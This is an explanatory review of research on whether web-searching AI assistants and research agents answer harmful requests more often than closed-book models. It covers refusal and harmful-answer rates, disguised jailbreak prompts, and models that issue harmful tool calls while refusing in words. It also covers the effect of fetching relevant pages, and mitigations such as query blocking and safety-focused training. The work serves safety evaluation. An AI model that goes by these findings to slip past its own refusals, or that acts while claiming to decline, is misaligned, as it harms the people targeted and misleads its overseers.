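# Hazardous information from AI assistants and research agents that search the web

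## How do AI assistants search the web, and what makes information hazardous?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The first versions were limited to closed-book answering, which means they answered only from what the model had learned in training, without searching or being given documents. Most assistants can now also query a search engine, read the pages it returns and cite them, so they can answer questions about events more recent than their training data.

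Developers train their models to decline requests for dangerous information, but much of that information is on the public web, where an assistant that searches can find it. Such an assistant might give people more harmful information than the same model would without searching, or give it in a form that is easier to use. Whether it does depends on the steps the assistant takes before it answers and on the type of harm.

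### From question to answer

According to Google's developer guide to search with its Gemini models, the model first analyses the request and determines whether a search could improve the answer. OpenAI's current web search tool also leaves the choice to the model, although one of OpenAI's older interfaces searches every time. Switching search on therefore does not guarantee a search, and an experiment that does only that may be testing a mixture of answers produced with and without one.

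If the model decides to search, it writes the query itself. One question can lead to several queries, and their wording may not closely match the user's. In Google's example, a prompt about the 2024 European football championship might lead the model to search for both the winner and the score of the final.

After a search returns results, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying, can open a page or look for a passage within it. In a process called retrieval, the software fetches outside text and places it in the model's input alongside the user's question. OpenAI lets developers choose how much search material to include, but when web search is on it caps the input at 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), even for models that could take more.

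Finally, the model writes its answer, usually with links. According to OpenAI, a model often consults more pages than it cites.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides what happens after the decision to search into four stages: query formulation, document retrieval, context augmentation (adding the page to the input) and response generation. A safeguard can act at any of them. The model can decline to search, a filter can block a page, and the model can still refuse after reading the page.

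### Assistants, answer engines and deep research agents

A search-enabled assistant is a chat model that can carry out this process during a conversation. In the simplest arrangement, which Microsoft offers as one of several search modes, the model sends the user's question straight to the search tool and answers from the top results. A reasoning model instead searches in a loop, reading the results each time and deciding whether to keep looking.

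An answer engine, such as Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode, is a search product that puts an AI-written answer above or in place of a list of links. Its users may not have been looking for an AI system. According to *AI features and your website*, Google designed Overviews to appear on queries where they add something to the ordinary results. The pages behind the answer come from Google's normal ranking systems, but the model also issues several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out, and these cover topics the user did not mention.

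A deep research agent plans a research task, runs many searches, reads the pages and writes a long cited report. According to the survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025), these agents revise their plans as they go, unlike older tools that depend on predefined workflows. Google says its agent reasons over what it has gathered at each step, chooses the next move, and writes the report once it has enough information. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, an intermediate model first asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request as a more detailed brief. A separate research model then works from that brief, sometimes for tens of minutes and across hundreds of sources. That model may therefore never receive the user's original wording, which matters if wording affects whether it helps.

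### One request in two systems

Suppose a homeowner asks how to fix a lawn that is full of weeds, an example Google uses to explain query fan-out. A closed-book model replies within seconds with sound but general advice: pull the weeds or apply a herbicide, mow high and reseed the bare patches. Because it can't search the web, it can't check whether a regulator has withdrawn a herbicide since the model was trained. It also has only one point at which it could decline the request, which is when it replies.

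A deep research agent might begin by asking where the lawn is and whether pets use it. It then breaks the job into queries. Google's examples include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The agent learns how to tell weeds apart from a university gardening page, the application rate from a product label, the rules on spraying from a local authority's site, and when to sow from a climate table. If the label rules out the homeowner's type of grass, the agent searches for an alternative. The homeowner gets a plan for their particular lawn, with dates, quantities and links. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* guide, a typical task uses about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens and costs one to three dollars, and most tasks should finish within 20 minutes.

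Every fact in that plan was public, but probably no single page contained the plan. The agent also made dozens of small decisions about what to search for and which pages to open, most of which would look unremarkable to anyone who saw them one at a time.

### Who could come to harm

An "information hazard" is information that can do damage simply by reaching someone. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the company's first public rules for how its models should behave, included a rule against providing such information. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rule combined information that enables catastrophes with information that enables or encourages self-harm, and he proposed a separate rule for each. A later version of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) still lists self-harm instructions and help with a violent act together as examples of harmful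 instructions. Mowshowitz's distinction is worth keeping because the two cases require different evidence, and software security needs a separate category.

When a person means to hurt others, an answer is dangerous to the extent that it lets them do something they could not do before. Vague or wrong instructions add little danger, and so do facts that any search would turn up in a minute.

The answer itself may harm a vulnerable person, such as someone in a mental health crisis or someone with a medical problem and a mistaken idea of the remedy, even when the information is common and nontechnical. The answer's tone matters, and so does whether it leaves out a warning. A curt refusal can also be a bad outcome, because it may leave the person without help. Even a request that sounds safe, such as an ordinary health question, can lead to harm if the answer is wrong.

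Administrators use write-ups of software flaws to decide what to patch, but attackers can use the same write-ups to find weaknesses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) classes cybersecurity and biology as "dual-use" subjects, in which a model can often answer safely at a high level but a sufficiently detailed answer could help an attacker. Refusing all security questions would harm defenders by withholding information they need.

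### What search could change

Search could matter because a model that would decline a request in plain conversation might answer it once it has a search tool or a web page.

Web search could also matter because each answer contains more information, even if the number of answers stays the same. The model may find figures, current product names or corrections to its own errors. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for the company's first research agent, lists among the risks a level of detail that its models "would not otherwise provide".

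The remaining possibility is that harmless pieces of information become hazardous when combined, as in the lawn example. OpenAI discusses this risk in connection with privacy. An address, a list of interests and the names of relatives may each reveal little about a person, but together they can reveal an unexpected amount, and an agent built to gather and combine sources makes them easier to put together. A tester could therefore find no dangerous sentence in the sources even though the agent's report is dangerous.

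These effects can occur separately, and a study that measures one may miss the others. None of them amounts to misuse uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at something harmful with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use.

### Refusal training, and what tools do to it

How a model learns to refuse helps explain why it might answer more often with search. According to Yuan and colleagues, developers have traditionally trained models to comply fully when a request looks safe and refuse outright when it does not, based on the user's apparent intent. This works against openly malicious requests but is unreliable for other requests. OpenAI's o3, for instance, fully answered one request and refused another that sought the same information but sounded more suspicious.

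For GPT-5 OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe-completion, which grades the answer instead of the request. During training, a reply earns a reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A general explanation that leaves out the operational detail can score well on both, and so can a refusal that points the user to something constructive.

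Both methods act mainly on the text of the reply. To use a tool, a model first writes a short structured command, such as "search for this" or "fetch that page", and a model that refuses a request in prose may still issue a harmful command. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* by giving five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The tools made bank transfers, retrieved patient records and changed grades, so the result concerns tool use in general and applies only indirectly to web search. The prompts also named specific tools in one condition and not in the other, so some of the gap may come from wording.

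Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a case closer to search. They gave seven small open models a web address and a tool to fetch the page. The models called the tool at least 95% of the time when asked to summarise the page, but the rate ranged from 8% to 90% when the request was harmful. About a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. These calls gave the user nothing, but they show that a model can fetch a page for a request it refuses. Training the models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in some cases but did not eliminate them.

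Nawal and colleagues point out in their other paper that developers designed the standard training techniques for models that generate text without outside information. A short harmful question resembles the examples in refusal training much more than the same question followed by several thousand words of ordinary text from a fetched web page. Companies know about this difference, and OpenAI added browsing-specific safety examples when it trained its research agent.

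### How studies score answers

The most informative experiments are matched comparisons, which test the same underlying model on the same requests with and without search. These experiments differ in what they count.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system declines. Gupta and colleagues count only refusals in words, so an empty reply or a tool call with no text does not qualify. They count an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then complies as compliance. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judge considers unsafe. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a system can also respond to a harmful request with something innocuous.

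A harmfulness score rates an answer on a graded scale. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, the scale runs from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers that score 3 or more count towards the harmful-answer rate. Nawal and colleagues preferred a scale because models that retrieve web pages often comply in part, which a safe-or-unsafe label would hide.

People cannot read every answer in a large experiment, so another AI model usually grades the answers and researchers check a sample. Nawal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and had people rescore 400 outputs. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 between the judge and the people, close to the 0.79 between two people. Gupta and colleagues checked their refusal judge, Claude Opus 5, against Claude Fable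 5 and found 97% agreement. Both models come from Anthropic and may share the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Judges of this kind also rate how harmful an answer looks without testing its instructions, and Nawal and colleagues advise using their scores to compare conditions rather than as an absolute measure of harm.

It also matters which answers a study includes. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues split the overall harmful-answer rate according to whether the model called the tool:

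P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm given no call)

Mistral-7B's results show why both terms are necessary. The model fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from memory, so its overall harmful-answer rate was 67%. A study that counted only answers based on a fetched page would have reported a rate of 8%.

A system that refuses less is also not necessarily more dangerous. OpenAI's safe-completion method trains models to give general information where they would previously have declined. When Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests than the version trained to refuse, and about as safe on malicious ones. A model that searches the web could likewise refuse less without being more dangerous if it finds a harmless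 page and summarises it.

A model's refusal rate does not determine how often it gives harmful answers. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. Without search, it refuses 80 and gives unsafe answers to 15 of the other 20. With search, it refuses only 60. If 15 of its 40 answers are unsafe, the harmful-answer rate has not changed, but if 30 are unsafe, the rate has doubled.

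## Do models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can search?

In most comparisons of the same model with and without retrieval, the model declines fewer harmful requests, or gives unsafe answers to more of them, when it can retrieve outside text. The change ranges from nothing measurable to tens of percentage points, and it tends to be smaller in larger models. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and several experiments used a stored copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web.

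### Retrieval without a choice

In the simplest design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents for every question, so the model never chooses whether to search. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

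Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers when they were given the retrieved paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

For about 95% of the questions, all five retrieved paragraphs were safe. Even on those questions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. The rate was 38.3% when at least one paragraph was unsafe, but most of those questions concerned malware and may have been riskier to begin with.

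Three models' harmful-answer rates changed little with retrieval. Zephyr-7B has no safety training and was already answering more than a third of the questions unsafely. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B appeared safe with retrieval because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions when given Wikipedia paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the only convincing null result, with a harmful-answer rate of 0.3% without retrieval and 0.7% with safe paragraphs.

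### Agents that search Wikipedia or the web

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, studied agents that choose whether to search. They tested each of five models without search, in an agent that could search Wikipedia, and in two agents that could search the open web through DuckDuckGo. They built the Wikipedia agent and one web agent with the Agno software framework, and the other web agent with AutoGen.

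One of the two harm benchmarks consists of 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest collection, on subjects such as violence and fraud. The table gives each model's refusal rate with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Closed-book | Wikipedia (Agno) | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% ± 3 | 68% ± 9 | 55% ± 9 | 82% ± 7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% ± 2 | 86% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 |
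| Gemma 3-4B | 98% ± 2 | 79% ± 7 | 78% ± 8 | 83% ± 7 |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 95% ± 4 | 81% ± 8 | 79% ± 9 | 78% ± 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% ± 3 | 85% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 | 85% ± 6 |

Every model refused less often in every agent than it did closed-book. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent's interval lies entirely below the closed-book interval; the exception is GPT-4o-mini with the Agno web agent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that broader access lowers refusals further, but the table only weakly supports this. In the Agno framework, only Qwen refused noticeably less often with the web than with Wikipedia, and the intervals overlap. In AutoGen, Qwen refused more often with the web than with Wikipedia. Putting the model in a search agent seems to have affected refusals more than what the agent could search.

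The other harm benchmark, SafeArena, contains 250 harmful tasks written for web agents. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 90% closed-book to between 62% and 72% as an agent, and Gemma's fell from 88% to between 57% and 63%. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the main comparison. It refused 75% ± 8 of the tasks closed-book and between 57% and 68% as an agent, but all three agent intervals touch or overlap the closed-book interval.

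Access to Wikipedia reduced refusals less in larger models. In a separate experiment with four sizes of Gemma 3, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of the XSTest prompts closed-book and 68% with Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the largest model's refusals still fell from 91% to 70%.

Yu and colleagues also gave the XSTest prompts to Operator, an OpenAI product that could carry out tasks on the web. It refused 79% ± 6 of them, compared with 97% ± 3 for their closed-book baseline. This is not a matched comparison, because Operator came with its own tools and instructions, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to agents built by researchers.

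The matched results also cannot separate the effect of search from that of the instructions that come with it. An agent framework adds instructions to search, fetch and summarise, which a closed-book model does not receive. Separating the two effects requires controlled experiments, such as those by Nawal and colleagues.

### Are fewer refusals always worse?

Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal rates in the table from XSTest's unsafe prompts only. The full collection also contains 250 safe prompts, which test whether models refuse too readily. Refusing fewer of those would be an improvement, but none of the fall in the table comes from them.

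In a separate test, Llama 3.2-3B was given the 250 safe prompts with and without web search. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, its answers averaged 4.45 with search and 4.39 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The test rated how harmful the answers were but did not count refusals, so it doesn't show whether search also reduced unnecessary refusals.

The safety scores for the unsafe prompts suggest that many of the extra answers Llama gave were not dangerous. Its refusal rate fell by 10 to 12 points in the agents. If every extra answer had scored 1, its average safety score would have fallen by at least 0.4, but it fell by only 0.08 to 0.15, from 4.96. Qwen's result is more worrying, because its average fell from 4.91 to 4.14 with the Agno web agent.

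### Safety prompts

Yu and colleagues tried a simple remedy, telling the agents to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query and to check the answer before giving it.

The safety prompt helped some models. On XSTest, it raised Qwen's refusal rate from 68% to 84% with Wikipedia and from 55% to 77% with the Agno web agent, though both remained well below the closed-book rate of 96%. Llama's Wikipedia agent rose to 97%, almost its closed-book rate. Mistral's web agents did not improve. GPT-4o-mini's web agents refused about 5 points more often with the safety prompt, but its Wikipedia agent refused less often with it (76% ± 7) than without it (85% ± 6).

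Nawal and colleagues found a similarly partial benefit in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They tested a safety warning, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, and the two together. Across six small models, these measures reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a page fetch by an average of 14 percentage points. Even with both measures, the models fetched a page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

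### Comparison with models that have no safeguards

Yu and colleagues claim that search agents built on safety-trained models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". The uncensored models were public versions of the four open models, modified to remove their refusal behaviour.

On the harm benchmarks, the main results contradict the part of the claim about refusals. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the model without safeguards refused less often than any of the three ordinary search agents. The gap varied widely. Qwen without safeguards refused 6% of the XSTest prompts, while its search agents refused at least 55%. Gemma without safeguards refused 75% of the same prompts, and its search agents refused 78% to 83%. On SafeArena, one Mistral search agent came within one percentage point of the model without safeguards.

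The claim fits the results of their social bias tests much better. Llama without safeguards declined 74% of one set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, while its search agents declined only 45% to 50%.

An additional experiment by Yu and colleagues is the one exception on the harm side. They gave Llama a Wikipedia search that matches passages by meaning instead of by keyword. This agent refused 68% of the XSTest prompts and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 78% and 54% for the version without safeguards, although its XSTest answers scored as slightly safer on average. The result comes from one model with one search method, which is not enough to support "often".

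### Harmful answers from search agents

Researchers at Amazon and the University of Illinois measured harmful answers directly. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared four systems:

- the base model, answering closed-book;
- automatic retrieval, which uses the user's request as the search query;
- a search agent, which decides whether to search and writes its own queries, up to three per request;
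- the same agent after further training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions.

The models searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the harmful-answer rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model | Closed-book | Automatic retrieval | Search agent | Agent trained for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
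| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

Zhan and colleagues summarise the rise as up to twofold for search agents and up to threefold after the training for correct answers, but the individual results don't all fit this summary. The largest increase after that training is about two and a half times, for the 7B model. Mistral-NeMo's rate rose almost sixfold when it became a search agent, although from a very low starting point.

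The 14B model gave harmful answers about as often when it worked as a search agent as when it answered closed-book. The search agent's rate was slightly lower on StrongREJECT and slightly higher (11.8% against 10.5%) on a broader set of 919 requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, but both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Automatic retrieval, however, roughly doubled the model's harmful-answer rate on both sets. The model seems to have been vulnerable to retrieved text but to have avoided most of the risk when it controlled its own searches.

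Zhan and colleagues also used 500 requests from WildTeaming, which disguises harmful requests to get past safeguards. Search made little difference with these requests, because the models already answered most of them harmfully without it. The 7B model gave harmful answers to 81.7% of them without search and 83.9% as a search agent.

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, repeated the comparison with the same three sets of requests, a different AI judge and two models of similar size. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate was 45.9% closed-book, 61.8% with automatic retrieval and 52.1% as a search agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 19.1%, 42.1% and 27.3%. As in the earlier comparison, harmful answers were more common with search than without it, and more common with automatic retrieval than with an agent that can choose not to search.

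### Safe and unsafe queries

Zhan and colleagues then grouped the answers by whether the agent had not searched, had written only safe queries, or had written at least one query that their AI judge considered unsafe. On the two sets of undisguised requests, harmful answers were least common when the agent did not search and most common when it wrote an unsafe query. Across the agents, the correlation between searching, especially with unsafe queries, and harmful answers was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On the disguised requests, the pattern was weaker and in some cases reversed.

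The experiment does not show that unsafe queries cause harmful answers, because the agent chose when to search and what to search for. An agent that is going to refuse has little reason to search, and one that is going to help is likely to write a query that serves the harmful purpose. An unsafe query could then be an early sign that the agent was going to comply, and the agent might have given the same answer without it. The three groups also contain different requests, some of which are harder to answer safely than others.

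Zhan and colleagues ran a more informative test, blocking unsafe queries from the 7B agent they had trained for correct answers. Its harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT fell from 36.3% to 31.1%, still more than twice the base model's closed-book rate. Removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered the rate only to 35.2%. Unsafe queries therefore account for only a small part of the increase in that agent's harmful answers.

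Blocking queries worked better for Shen and colleagues, cutting their Qwen agent's average rate from 52.1% to 43.5%. Most of that drop came from the disguised requests. On StrongREJECT, the rate fell only from 32.3% to 28.1%.

### Training an agent to search safely

Since filters did so little, Zhan and colleagues changed the agent's training. Their method, SafeSearch, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a score determines which behaviour becomes more likely. They mixed about 79,000 factual questions with about 12,000 requests from WildTeaming's training set. On a factual question, the agent earned a reward for the correct answer. On a safety request, leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, its reward was

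R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

Here F is the score for the final answer, which is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. Each v is the score for one search query: +1 if the query is safe, −3.5 if it is unsafe, and 0 if the agent did not make it. A flat refusal without a search earns 0.5. A safe and fully helpful answer after one safe query earns about 2, and an unsafe answer after one unsafe query earns about −0.77. This gives the agent an incentive to look for something safe and useful to say instead of refusing.

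Compared with training only for correct answers, this training reduced the 7B model's harmful-answer rate by more than 90% on all three sets. The rate fell from 32.4% to 2.2% on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, from 36.3% to 0.2% on StrongREJECT and from 87.3% to 1.9% on WildTeaming. Accuracy on factual questions did not suffer. All three rates are far below those of the original closed-book model, so a search agent can be at least as safe as the model it came from.

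The query scores make up a tiny part of the reward, but without them the rate on StrongREJECT was 5.8% instead of 0.2%. After training, the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that led to a search also fell from 68.6% to 4.9%, so much of what the agent learned may have been when not to search.

There are several reasons to treat the 90% figure as the favourable end of a range:

- The 3B model improved less. Its harmful-answer rate on WildTeaming fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%.
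- The AI judge that scored the final results had also supplied the rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. When Zhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rescore the 7B agents, the reductions were between 79% and 85%. In their checks, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human safety labels more often than the original judge did.
- The conference version of the paper, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026), reports smaller gains for the 7B model with the same reward settings. There the final rates are 6.7%, 3.3% and 15.6%, and the headline claim is a reduction of over 70%.
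- In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, SafeSearch lowered the average rate by about 65% for Qwen and 44% for Llama, relative to agents trained for correct answers. They were presenting a rival method, however, and had less reason to tune this one carefully.

Safety training modestly increased unnecessary refusals. On 300 prompts designed to trigger them, the SafeSearch agent refused 12.1%, compared with 5.4% for the untrained agent and 1.0% for the agent trained only for correct answers.

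### Newer models and other tools

Apart from companies' own tests, these comparisons of search mostly involve models from 2025 or earlier. The best matched evidence on newer models concerns other tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests that combined a picture with text to eleven models that can read images. The models' tools could label a picture, zoom in on it, read text in it or run code on it, but none could search the web.

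All eleven models refused fewer harmful requests with tools than without them, on all three benchmarks. The share of requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, the smallest rise of the eleven.

These effects are consistent but smaller than the differences between models. GPT-5.4 with tools refused more reliably than Gemini 3.1 Pro without them. Claude Opus 4.7 without tools failed to refuse 20.8% of the requests, a higher share than Opus 4.6 with tools. The effect was larger in a commercial system with built-in image tools. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% in its "Agentic Vision" form.

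Takehi and colleagues also addressed a weakness of the earlier comparisons, which is that agents receive different instructions. They repeated the test on five commercial models with very short prompts, and tools still raised the failure rate by 3.8 points, close to the 4.2 points in the main experiment. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate hardly changed (34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake), so new information from the tool was not necessary for the effect. This makes it more plausible that search has a similar effect, although a web page can contain directly harmful material, which a cropped photograph usually does not.

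*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports absolute rates for some fairly recent commercial models in an experiment closer to search. The models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly supported the harmful purpose. With requests in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of them, and 44% of its answers after a fetch were harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page for 49%, and 21% of its answers after a fetch were harmful. Both models therefore fetched the page and then answered harmfully for about 10% of all requests (the product of the two rates). The same calculation gives about 22% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment had no closed-book condition, so it does not show how many of those harmful answers the models would have given anyway.

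### Questions that have no answer

Search also makes models less likely to decline harmless questions that they should decline because they have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which covers questions that require several linked facts, search reversed 20% to 67% of the refusals that were correct without it, depending on the model, and corrected only 4% to 17% of the failures.

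Nothing in these questions should trigger safety training, so weakened safety training cannot explain the result. The same general tendency of models to answer once they have started a search may explain part of the fall in refusals of harmful requests.

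## Why does searching make a refusal less likely?

The best-supported explanation is that a page on the subject of a harmful request makes a model more likely to answer, even if the page contains nothing harmful. Fetching the page in response to the request seems to add a smaller effect. Both effects vary widely between models, and most of the evidence comes from small open models.

Search adds instructions, makes the model's input longer, fills it with text about the subject, and has the model act on the request before it answers. The comparisons described so far cannot separate the effects of these changes on refusals.

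### Holding the page fixed

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues used their AgentREVEAL framework to vary these things separately. They chose the web pages and saved copies, so every model received the same text, and then changed how the text reached the model. Differences between conditions therefore cannot come from what the model found, but the method leaves out the model's own choice of queries and pages.

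The 320 requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection that covers subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. One model wrote search queries to find pages, and another, GPT-4, scored the results from 1 to 5 for relevance and for stance. Relevance measures how close a page is to the subject of the request, and the team kept only pages that scored 3 or more. Stance measures how fully the page would fulfil the request if it were given as an answer. A safety warning would score 1, and a page that supplies everything requested would score 5. The final collection, HarmURLBench, contains 1,405 pages, with at most one page per request at each stance score.

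Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests in four conditions. GPT-4o scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the average score across the models and, for conditions that included a page, across all five stances.

| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Pasted text | The text of the page and the request in one message | 2.47 |
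| Fetched page | A web address and the request in one message, with a tool to fetch the page | 2.66 |
| Page fetched in advance | An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in the next message | 2.44 |

More than three-quarters of the rise from 1.80 to 2.66 occurred with pasted text, when the model had no tool. The harmful-answer rate rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched page.

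The rise was largest for cybercrime, at 1.5 points. It was small for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the collection, because the models often fulfilled those from memory and already averaged 3.14 on them without a page.

### Does fetching the page add anything?

Models scored 0.19 points higher when they fetched the page than when its text was pasted into the prompt. Different instructions may explain part of this gap, because only the models with a tool were told to call it first and then use the result to answer the request. Three of the eight models scored as high with pasted text as with a fetched page, or slightly higher.

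The comparison with a page fetched in advance is better controlled, because the tool, the instructions and the page are the same and only the timing differs. Seven of the eight models gave less harmful answers when they had fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, and the average difference was 0.22 points. Nawal and colleagues call this effect "commitment bias". On their account, a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

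The extra message could also explain the difference, since it might give the model another opportunity to refuse. To test this, the team put a neutral greeting before the combined request in six models. Harmfulness fell by 0.10 points, about a third as much as when the page was fetched in advance. The team also tested whether a page loses influence as the conversation continues. Adding one unrelated question after an advance fetch lowered harmfulness by a further 0.11 points on average, and adding a second lowered it by only 0.02 more. Timing itself therefore seems to matter, although part of the measured effect comes from the longer conversation.

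The timing effect was smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models. It fell from 0.41 points in the model with 3 billion parameters to 0.21 points in the one with 32 billion.

Fetching in advance did not make the models less useful. In a small test on trivia questions, their accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. But the method is much better suited to an assistant that works from a document the user supplies than to one that searches, because a search assistant normally needs the request before it can choose a page.

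### Pages that oppose the harmful act

Even pages with a stance of 1, such as safety warnings, fact-checks and counterarguments, raised the models' average harmfulness score, from 1.80 with no page to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox". The average was about 2.7 for pages with a stance of 2, 3 or 4, and 2.91 for the most enabling pages.

The paper describes the effect of opposing pages as a 25% increase. This figure comes from the ratio of two averages on a scale that starts at 1, so it does not mean that a quarter more of the answers were harmful.

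The effect also varied widely between models and was statistically reliable in five of the eight. It was 0.93 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly lower with an opposing page than without one. The average effect was about 0.70 points among the four Qwen models and about 0.20 among the other four, so a different selection of models could have produced a much smaller average.

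Nawal and colleagues summarise the rise in harmfulness, ΔH, as

ΔH = α + βB + γs

Here B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a fully enabling one. The timing effect β is 0.22, and the stance effect γ is 0.66 (2.91 minus 2.25). α is the rise from an opposing page on the right subject that the model fetched in advance. If timing matters as much for opposing pages as it does on average, α is about 0.23, and roughly half of the paradox comes from the timing of the fetch.

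The stance term is the least reliable of the three. Every delivery condition can use the same page, but comparing stances requires different pages, which may also differ in length, authority or wording.

### Pages on another subject

Nawal and colleagues tested whether any fetched page would have the same effect by replacing the relevant pages with pages on other dangerous subjects. The replacements covered malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a flaw in the Linux operating system, and some gave instructions. Average harmfulness fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Dangerous material unrelated to the request was therefore not enough to weaken a refusal.

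An alternative explanation for this result is that models declined simply because the page did not cover the subject, since the prompt told them to carry out the request "based on the content" of the page. The scoring scale does not distinguish that from a refusal on safety grounds.

A further test partly addresses this. Six models first fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request with no instruction to use the article. Their average score was about 1.74, close to their average with no page, even though they had no reason to look for the answer in the article. A tool call that returns an unrelated page does not seem to weaken refusals by itself.

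Yu and colleagues appear to disagree, because they concluded that the fall in refusals is largely independent of the retrieved text. But they reached that conclusion by changing how deeply and accurately their agents searched. Even a shallow search for a subject tends to return pages about it, so both findings could be correct. Similarly, the fake zoom tool that Takehi and colleagues used gave the model no new information but did return a picture relevant to the request.

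Relevance is difficult to remove because it also makes search results useful. When Nawal and colleagues gave six models full pages, harmfulness across the models was 0.92 points higher than with no page. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary reduced this rise to 0.58 points. Giving the models only the passages that best matched the request reduced it only slightly, to 0.88.

Filtering out dangerous pages would not solve the problem, because Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged only 39.4% of the most enabling pages and 18.8% of the opposing ones. Checking the finished answers worked much better, cutting the harmful-answer rate with fetched pages from 46.4% to 5.1%, but it had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.

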